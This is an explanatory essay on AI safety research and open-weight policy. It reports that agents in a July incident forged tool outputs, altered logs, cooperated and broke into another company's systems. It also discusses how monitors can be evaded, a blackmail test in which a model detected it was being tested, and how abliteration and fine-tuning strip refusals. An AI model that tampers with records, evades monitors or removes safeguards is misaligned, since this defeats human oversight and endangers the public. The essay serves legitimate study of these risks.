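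The evidence that studying activations protects developers from their own models is weaker. Google uses probes in Gemini to look for misuse by customers, not for aims Gemini itself may have. The July investigations therefore support the case for monitoring much more than the case for interpretability.

### When the tools don't work

Tools protect a willing operator only if they work, and some of the researchers who build them have doubts. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a published conversation with Josh Clymer, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) discussed waning enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. These are small neural networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that these features would reveal what a model was representing, but recent findings had cast doubt on the method's practical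 use. Nanda and Clymer described how the field was shifting from seeking a complete understanding of models to solving particular problems.

That shift makes the goal less ambitious, but it also makes failure easier to detect. Researchers can measure whether a probe catches more harmful requests than a less expensive method does, and stop using the probe if it doesn't, whereas nobody knows how to measure whether they fully understand a model.

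Control has a different weakness because its monitors are software. A commenter on a post by Buck Shlegeris worried that control researchers had not adjusted to how well models can now hack. The commenter wrote that many monitors expose something a capable model could attack, and that companies often run models with little or no refusal training, give them targets and watch them less closely than usual.

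The July agents tried to interfere with the records of their own behaviour. More than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contained false tool outputs that agents had deliberately produced. All the ones the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs, but in the material from 7 to 13 July the investigators found no successful change to the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. The record survived because the agents could not reach that source. This is encouraging evidence for one design, though a more capable model might get further.

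A monitor can be unreliable and still be useful. Suppose that it has a 30% chance of catching any one forbidden action, and that an agent needs ten such actions to do serious damage. If the monitor's misses are independent of one another, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. An attack by hundreds of agents over several days gives a monitor far more than ten chances. The calculation is much less favourable if the agent knows what the monitor overlooks, because it can then choose ten actions of that kind. It is also less favourable for misuse, where one harmful answer may be all that a person needs. Weak monitors are therefore most useful against long, complicated misbehaviour by a model that hasn't learned to evade them.

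A faulty precaution can do harm if it leads an operator to continue. In early July, OpenAI's staff closed one route that the agents had used, rebuilt the damaged service and resumed testing. The repairs were sensible, but the staff did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet. Within days the agents were doing both again. Researchers can reduce this danger by testing how often a safeguard fails before anyone relies on it, and operators can reduce it by waiting when they can't explain a failure.

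### Whether willing operators stay willing

Competition could also undo the case for this research. A company may intend to use every precaution and then abandon the expensive ones when a rival is about to overtake it. If enough companies did this, Dickson's argument would apply to closed models too. Developers would not use the research on most of the dangerous systems, partly because of public weights and partly because of competition.

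Shlegeris's description of his work contains a partial answer. He looks for techniques that suit a developer who needs a certain amount of value from its AI, so his research has to consider how much a precaution would delay the developer or reduce that value. A company with a two-month lead would probably reject a safeguard that delayed every release by six weeks. It has much less reason to reject an activation probe, which takes little compute. Making precautions less burdensome won't persuade a company that doesn't care about the risk, but a company under pressure will keep more of them.

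Someone still has to install even inexpensive tools. Nanda and Clymer discussed how hard it is to deploy control systems inside AI companies, and stressed the need to show practical benefits to the people whose support a project requires. The July attack may have made that easier, because an employee who wants better monitoring can now point to a real break-in instead of a laboratory experiment.

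OpenAI's response gives some grounds for optimism. In August 2024 Shlegeris doubted that evidence of misalignment would persuade developers to slow down, and two years later OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs. It also wrote that it would slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. But OpenAI did this only after its agents had attacked another company, which is a much stronger reason to slow down than the evidence Shlegeris had in mind. A delay after one public embarrassment is also a poor guide to what the company would do if the evidence were ambiguous and a competitor were close behind.

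One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The July agents were fairly easy to investigate because they wrote down what they were doing and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A more capable model that did try to deceive people might leave no such record, and then even an operator willing to slow down might not realise it needed to.

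A company also has less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. Hugging Face and Modal's customer suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's mistakes. Unless a company expects such harm to lead to lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation, it will tend to spend less on control than the public would want. Research can make precautions cheaper, but it can't make a company care as much about harm to others as about harm to itself.

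### How to divide the research effort

Dickson and Shlegeris disagree most directly about what researchers should work on. Dickson wants a quick increase in research on systems whose operators take no precautions, and in funding for that research. Shlegeris's reply explains why control research has its current focus, but it doesn't establish that the field as a whole has the right balance, because funders could still pay other people to study unsupervised models.

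Comparing the size of each danger isn't enough to settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that unsupervised deployments account for 90% of the expected harm from AI and supervised ones for 10%. Suppose also that another year of research could reduce the harm from supervised deployments by 20%, but from unsupervised ones by only 1%.

| Where the year of research goes | Share of expected harm | Reduction within that share | Reduction in total harm |
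|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised deployments | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Unsupervised deployments | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

The year is better spent on supervised deployments, even though they cause far less of the harm. Research on unsupervised ones would have to reduce their harm by more than 2.2% to be the better choice. Dickson's own view that no existing technical measure reaches a reckless operator's copy is a reason to expect slow progress there. But few people have tried, and early work in a neglected field sometimes finds things that further work in a crowded one would not. Nobody has good estimates for these numbers, so the calculation can't settle which side is right, but it does show that Dickson's case requires a promising line of research as well as a large danger.

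A commenter on his post asked what kind of research he was proposing and doubted that the problem needed much more. The commenter thought the only sensible policy was to avoid releasing open models that can do AI research by themselves, and to draw the line before a model can fully copy itself and adapt without human help. That would take advocacy more than experiments. Another commenter thought dangerous people would get capable models regardless, and wanted companies to devote overwhelmingly more computing power to defence than to anything that helps attackers. A third wanted governments to shut down all frontier AI development immediately.

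These proposals compete for money and attention, but the choice between them also depends on beliefs about regulation. Someone who thinks governments can stop dangerous releases has less reason to want research on models that are already public. Dickson doubts that governments can stop them, at least without intrusive surveillance, so he has more reason than his critics to look for a technical answer.

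The two kinds of research also overlap more than the calculation assumes. If Shlegeris is right that controlled models can help defend against uncontrolled ones, work on supervised deployments also reduces some of the harm from unsupervised ones. In the example, a 1% reduction in the harm from unsupervised deployments would raise the total benefit of that work from 2.0% to 2.9%. Conversely, a method that makes good behaviour hard to remove from a downloaded model might also help a company avoid weakening that behaviour by accident in its own training.

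## The case that open weights make interpretability research possible

Interpretability researchers outside the big AI companies mostly study models whose developers have published the weights. If developers stopped publishing weights, new interpretability research would happen mainly within the companies that train the models. Everyone else would have to rely on older models or on whatever access the companies chose to give.

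### Why researchers need the weights

Someone using a closed model through an ordinary API sends text and gets text back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of most outside evaluations today. It is enough for testing how a model behaves and for some control research, such as building a monitor that reads another model's output. But most interpretability methods need the model's activations, which an ordinary API doesn't return.

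Researchers usually want to alter activations as well as record them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that links patterns in Claude's activations to words the model is inclined to use later. The researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Partway through the computation, they found the pattern for "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The pattern might have been a by-product rather than something Claude used to reach its answer, so they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. API customers see only the model's output, so they could not have found or replaced the pattern.

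The same method affected how Anthropic interpreted a safety test. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, although some earlier Claude models did. But its activations contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model may have behaved well originally partly because it detected a test. An outside evaluator with access only to the model's text could have suspected this but could not have run the experiment.

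Anthropic could run interpretability experiments on Claude because it has the model's weights. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the same kind of experiment without asking permission.

### What outsiders have done with open models

Hardware is still an obstacle. To train a sparse autoencoder, a team has to run the model on a great deal of text, record the activations and train a second network on them. Some teams publish the results as feature dictionaries, so that others can look up which features are active in a model without repeating the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced dictionaries for every size of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which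 few universities could afford.

Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope made possible research on why models state falsehoods, how to find secrets that a model knows, and how to train safer models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* that they built the second version in response to a surge of work with such tools. But the Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so the release doesn't mean the team considers the method settled.

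Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but has published tools for studying other companies' models. In May 2025 it released software for circuit tracing, a method that partially reconstructs the steps by which a model arrived at an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that the company's researchers had already used the software to study how Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B reason in multiple steps and handle several languages. The Gemma version relies on components that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope. People can explore the results in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists later extensions to the software and video lessons from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

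Publication also lets outsiders find faults in the tools. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly all of them base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Another team thought the assistant versions were closer to what people use, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides dictionaries for those versions of Qwen3. The team trained them on public text instead of Alibaba's private data so that others could reproduce the work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well published dictionaries account for what happens inside a model. One Gemma dictionary left about 12% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and one Llama dictionary left about 42%. A researcher who relies on such a dictionary could miss whatever happens in the unexplained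 part.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, shows how much a small team can do with other people's models and dictionaries. An earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), had found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations, meaning one pattern of change in the model's internal numbers. That paper treated all harmful requests as a single class. But models also decline requests because they lack an ability, because the question is too vague, or because a harmless question looks dangerous. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues asked whether all these refusals work in the same way.

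They assembled 11 sets of prompts, each representing one kind of refusal, and used three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each set they found the direction that best distinguished requests of that kind from ordinary ones. They then compared every pair of directions, a and b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by a missing ability or a vague question. So the model's activations differ between kinds of refusal.

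Next the researchers strengthened each direction while the model responded to 200 test prompts. Half the prompts were harmful requests and half were harmless, and the unaltered model had refused 50 of each and answered the other 50. Strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse more often, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

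Published dictionaries for Gemma and Llama helped explain this. Joad and colleagues found a core of features that were active in many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. Strengthening any of the directions seems to activate the common core. The team couldn't check this in the Qwen model because it found no public dictionary for that version. The study is also limited because all three models are small and the team examined the features only at the point just before the model begins its answer. Developers can still learn from it that increasing a model's general tendency to refuse is a poor way to make it safer, because the model also becomes less useful.

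### Whether the findings carry over to closed models

Nobody outside the companies that built Claude and GPT-6 Astra can repeat the refusal study on those models. If leading closed models work differently inside, research on a nine-billion-parameter model may reveal little about them. Google DeepMind wrote that some behaviours emerge only at larger scale, which is one reason it extended its tools to a 27-billion-parameter model. Arditi and colleagues also warned that their finding might not hold for larger models or the leading closed ones.

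Some findings hold across a range of open models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they examined. The largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models came from several companies with different training methods. The finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, and it gives some reason to expect something similar in closed models. However, a developer may since have trained a model to refuse in a less simple way.

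More direct evidence comes from researchers who tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings about Claude in open models. Anthropic released the code for its word-linking method, and the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. However, according to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the critic Hoel ran the code on open-weight models and found no clear sign of the three stages that Anthropic had described in Claude's layers. Hoel regards this as evidence against the division into stages. It could also mean that Claude has a structure the open models lack, which only someone with access to Claude's weights can check.

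These tests began with a closed model and moved to open ones. Research that begins with open models has to transfer to closed ones, and methods transfer more easily than findings. Engineers must train a probe on activations from the model it will monitor, as Google did for Gemini, but they can first use an open model to work out which designs are worth trying. A claim about how models refuse requests needs new evidence for each important new model.

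The best open-weight models already trail closed ones by only months, and more capable ones would narrow the gap. Yet much of the published work uses far smaller models, partly because they are cheaper to run and researchers have already trained dictionaries of features for them. Publishing a leading model's weights therefore doesn't ensure that outsiders will study it in depth, which also requires someone to pay for the computers.

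### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, argues that openness can make AI safer. Its signatories say that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let many researchers and developers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, where public scrutiny can provide better security than secrecy. They also acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

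Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI. He interprets it as an attempt to prevent American restrictions. Many signatories would also gain commercially from wide use of open models, but that does not affect whether their argument about research is correct.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good, valuable to researchers and others. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its assertions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote, "It seems at least as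 likely to me that the opposite will be true."

Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open models pose more risk. He says there may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer, and mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio.

Neither side offers much evidence about safeguards. The signatories give no example of a safeguard that outsiders developed because they had a model's weights. Amodei's main example is biological weapons, where he expects attack to be much faster than defence. That is a reason to worry about releasing a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that openness makes safeguards harder to invent. The tests he proposes could reveal what a model would help an attacker do, but nobody can test in advance what outside researchers would learn from having it.

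Research supports the letter's claim about examining models more strongly than its claim about safeguards. Outside researchers have used open weights to test published tools and to correct an oversimplified account of refusal. The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can often rewrite the faulty lines, and most users will install the new version because they want the flaw gone. But a researcher who finds out why a model answers dangerous requests may have no reliable way to stop it, and the people who want dangerous answers will keep the old version.

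### Gomes's argument against restriction

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives a different reason to doubt that restricting open weights would improve safety. He argues that if governments restrict them without offering a supervised alternative, the danger will move to places where nobody is monitoring it. He expects some people to get capable AI through informal channels and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation, while countries that can't train their own models become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

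He is concerned for poorer countries because computing power is unevenly distributed. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had specialised AI chips. Open weights let others adapt models they could never have trained. Researchers are in a similar position, as the Qatari refusal study depended on three models that American and Chinese companies had chosen to publish.

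Gomes's evidence for displacement is less direct. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules about chips and chatbots, but not how many would evade a rule about weights or how capable the models they obtained would be. A restriction that a few determined people evade in secret might still reduce the total danger if it stops many others.

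Gomes wants to govern open weights through chips that can keep a verifiable record of large training runs and that check in periodically with an authority. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copying. This restriction would remove much of what makes a model open-weight. Research might still be possible if the approved machines let scientists record and alter activations, but someone would decide who could use those machines. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these features would stay in use for years.

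### When research helps people remove safeguards

Access for researchers also carries a risk, as the refusal direction illustrates. Arditi and colleagues studied models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

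The researchers also showed that someone with the weights could make the change permanent. This took less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed, although the altered models did consistently worse on a test of truthfulness. Abliteration grew out of this work, and altered models have since spread widely on Hugging Face.

Interpretability research gave people an easier way to remove a safeguard, and both the discovery and its abuse required open weights. This complicates the claim that open weights serve safety research, because in this case the research weakened the protections on the models that made it possible.

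People could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning, so Arditi and colleagues judged before publishing that their method made this only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They were right that the safeguard was already fragile, but fine-tuning took more technical work and required examples of harmful answers, which their method did not need. The method probably helped mainly people who lacked the skill or patience for fine-tuning. Those people are less likely than a skilled attacker to do something catastrophic, but there are more of them.

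Publishing the finding also warned developers that safety training can have a very shallow effect. Before 2024, a company might have taken its model's consistent refusals as a sign that the training had gone deep. The project's lead researcher was independent and supported by a charitable fund. Closed developers can use the warning without exposing their own models to the attack.

Later work has complicated the original account. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were too vague or beyond its abilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal, rather than a single one. The same year, Zhao and colleagues distinguished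 the direction for refusing a request from the one that represents the request as harmful. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

The separation that Zhao and colleagues found is useful to defenders because a monitor that watches for the sign of harm could still raise an alarm after an attacker has stopped the model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of apparent nonsense that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing when it was added to a harmful request. They found that the string worked largely by suppressing the refusal direction. A developer who understands how an attack works can train against it or look for its traces. According to *Minionese*, researchers have used the 2024 finding to build defences as well as attacks.

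A monitor built on this knowledge, like any other monitor, helps only where the operator keeps it running. A safeguard that works on copies held by hostile actors would have to be part of the weights and hard to find and remove, even for someone who has read the same research.

### Research access without publication

Governments or companies could try to keep the research and avoid the risk of releasing weights by giving vetted researchers structured access, which means supervised use of a closed model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that access to internals allows the most accurate evaluations, because it gives evaluators many more ways to test a model. This access also carries the greatest security risk, because someone who can see enough of a model's activations may be able to reconstruct parts of it, and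 perhaps recover weights. Companies can reduce the risk by offering a special API that keeps the weights on their servers, or by having researchers work on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes clean rooms, isolated environments where outsiders can analyse sensitive information with less chance of a leak.

| | Ordinary API | Structured access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers record and alter activations? | No | Yes, within agreed limits | Yes |
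| Can they study leading closed models? | Only from the outside | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the question? | The researcher, within the terms of service | The researcher and the company | The researcher |
| Can others repeat the work? | While the same model remains available | Only if the company admits them | Yes, with suitable hardware |

Structured access would let researchers check whether findings carry over, by testing a result from Gemma on Claude itself. Its biggest drawback is that researchers would be less independent. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face attack, even though they were reading transcripts, and a company would probably be more protective of its model's internals. It might turn away a critic, or end a project that was producing embarrassing results.

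Vetting also takes time, so companies will tend to give access to established organisations with a specific purpose. Arditi's refusal project began in a mentoring programme, and a company might not have seen why an independent researcher needed access to its best model. A law could require companies to admit people they would not choose. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title includes independent evaluation. A right to audit a model for danger would still give researchers less freedom than being able to investigate whatever they find interesting.

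Many people could develop methods on open models that are too weak to do much harm, and a smaller group could then test the most promising methods on leading closed models. If the findings carry over well, researchers have less need for developers to publish their most dangerous models. Otherwise, researchers need access to the closed models anyway, and releasing a somewhat weaker open model won't fully replace it. Research needs are therefore a stronger reason to publish models like Gemma 3 than to publish every new model as soon as it is ready.

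Many experts favour a staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Outside researchers would eventually get the weights, but perhaps only after the company had moved its customers to a newer model. A flaw they found then might already have affected millions of people, and they would have to check whether the newer model had it too.

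## How well safeguards survive deliberate modification

People who want to remove an open-weight model's safeguards have the same access to the model as the researchers who study those safeguards. How well a safeguard holds up depends mostly on what it changed in the model. Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to requests for help with a weapon, but leaves most of the knowledge it would need to answer. A model trained without the relevant texts never acquires much of that knowledge, and researchers have found this kind of safeguard far harder to reverse.

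### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict a huge amount of text, including a lot about chemistry, biology and computer security. The developer later uses far fewer examples to train it to recognise and decline certain requests, but this training doesn't require the model to lose any of that knowledge.

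Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe what fine-tuning usually adds as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. Refusal fits this description. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal, and that suppressing this direction leaves the rest of the model almost intact.

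In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could suppress its refusals. The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences and tested them in much greater detail.

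### The danger that refusals conceal

A model's refusals make it hard to tell how dangerous the model would be without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, measured this for models from two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they put hundreds of harmful requests to each model, including 283 about biological weapons, and recorded how often it complied. For knowledge, they used a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The team then multiplied the two results:

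effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the amount by which this number rises when someone removes the safeguards.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. After the team removed the safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%. Their accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The table shows what these figures would imply under the simplifying assumption that both models complied with 5% of requests before the removal and 95% after.

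| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Capability with safeguards | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards intact, but the larger model is considerably more dangerous when the safeguards are removed. A developer that tests only the version it intends to publish will therefore miss most of this difference, and more of it as its models improve.

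The measure is crude. A model that complied with every request but knew nothing would still score 0.25, because random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. Measured from that baseline, the largest model knows about twice as much as the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their measure will overstate the danger if models answer truly dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. Both problems affect the estimate of how much the models know, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that refusals disappear while knowledge remains.

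Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered a model's accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, whether the training data was harmful or harmless, though larger models lost less. Abliteration caused no comparable loss, but the team lacked the hardware to try it on the largest Llama model.

### Defences that developers add after pretraining

Some researchers have tried to make good behaviour harder to remove. They might simulate an attack during training and reward the model for still refusing afterwards, or scramble the activations that harmful requests produce. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples.

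Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. The results differ partly because defenders usually train against a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can study the finished model and keep trying until something works.

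In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For nearly every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because an attack can also damage a model so badly that it is of little use to a criminal. Without the limit, one attack reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

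An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. The main tests covered models with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on two larger models gave similar or worse results, including 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

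The most effective defence, TAR, lowered one model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. It also reduced the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it, so few people would choose the defended model over an undefended one. Most of the lost accuracy came from wrong answers, though part came from failing to answer in the required format.

The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. With settings tuned for this weaker attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences brought a score below 0.82. They might help when a small amount of harmful material gets into training data by mistake, but they would do little against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

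All this assumes the attacker trains the model. Someone with the weights can also interfere with the model while it runs or edit the weights directly, as in abliteration, and defences against fine-tuning may not protect against either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models against this kind of tampering. One had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The tampering substantially raised the rate of harmful answers without any retraining.

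In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) added a self-destructive safeguard to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in each of three test sets. After abliteration, the rates rose to between 73% and 96%. The safeguard would damage the model only if an attacker fine-tuned it, and abliteration involved no fine-tuning.

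TAR did better in these tests. Abliteration raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 26% on one test set, from 4% to 62% on another, and from 29% to 33% on the third. These figures overstate how often any one altered model would give harmful answers, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions answered it. They also developed a defence that trains a model against abliteration. It reduced the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20%, which is useful progress, but many attacks still succeeded.

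Hossain, who led the work on TamperBench, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee a public model's safety once someone chooses to modify it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla called the results "sobering" but said open-weight models are essential to AI research and accountability.

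### How far altered models have spread

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Other counts differ because they come from different dates and search terms. Casper found about 7,000 models in November 2025 by searching for either "uncensored" or "abliterated", and CBS News counted more than that under "abliterated" alone.

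The Financial Times tested some altered models the same month with Alice, an AI security company, and the Irish Times published the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the toxicity of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details and answered a question about a chemical attack. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it tests its open models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

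The tool's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He had an interest in making the tool sound popular, but even a much lower total would mean that many people have obtained models with refusals removed without needing to know how to alter them.

These figures are weak evidence of harm. One original model can have dozens of altered versions, so thousands of listings don't represent thousands of different abilities. A download doesn't show that anyone used the model, or for what. Some people want a model without refusals for legitimate work. Cybersecurity researchers need to discuss attacks, for example, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Others use altered models to generate pornography. People who run these models on their own computers leave no central record, so nobody can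 say how large each group is.

Some anecdotes describe worse uses. WXXI News reported that someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. A user on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for the tool the Financial Times had tested. Neither story shows that the model made an attack possible or provided information the person could not have found elsewhere.

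The newspaper's tests have a similar limit. They show that altered models respond to harmful questions, but the responses may be wrong or may repeat textbook material. The judge in TamperBench likewise rated how convincing an answer was without establishing that the instructions would work.

The evidence of actual harm is much stronger for image generators than for language models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who create sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, without moderation. Producing such an image is itself the harm. A person who gets instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, so the number of altered language models is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

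### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. The most detailed public test of this approach comes from O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying mainly how much text about potentially dangerous biology they removed from the training data.

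The team drew a list of technical terms from more than 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats, then used a program to search the training data for these terms. In the strictest version, the team discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. In a second version, the team ran some of the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

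The researchers then tested the models' knowledge of subjects relevant to a biological threat. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they first dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

The filtered models scored far worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and close to random guessing on the harder version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

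The team then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models still had considerably less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much training of this kind as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those later defences but did not change the effect of filtering.

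This resistance is large only by comparison. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced AI chips, or about $100 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

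A simpler way around the filter is to give the model the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant paper's abstract. An AI agent that can search the web or read a folder of documents could find such material itself.

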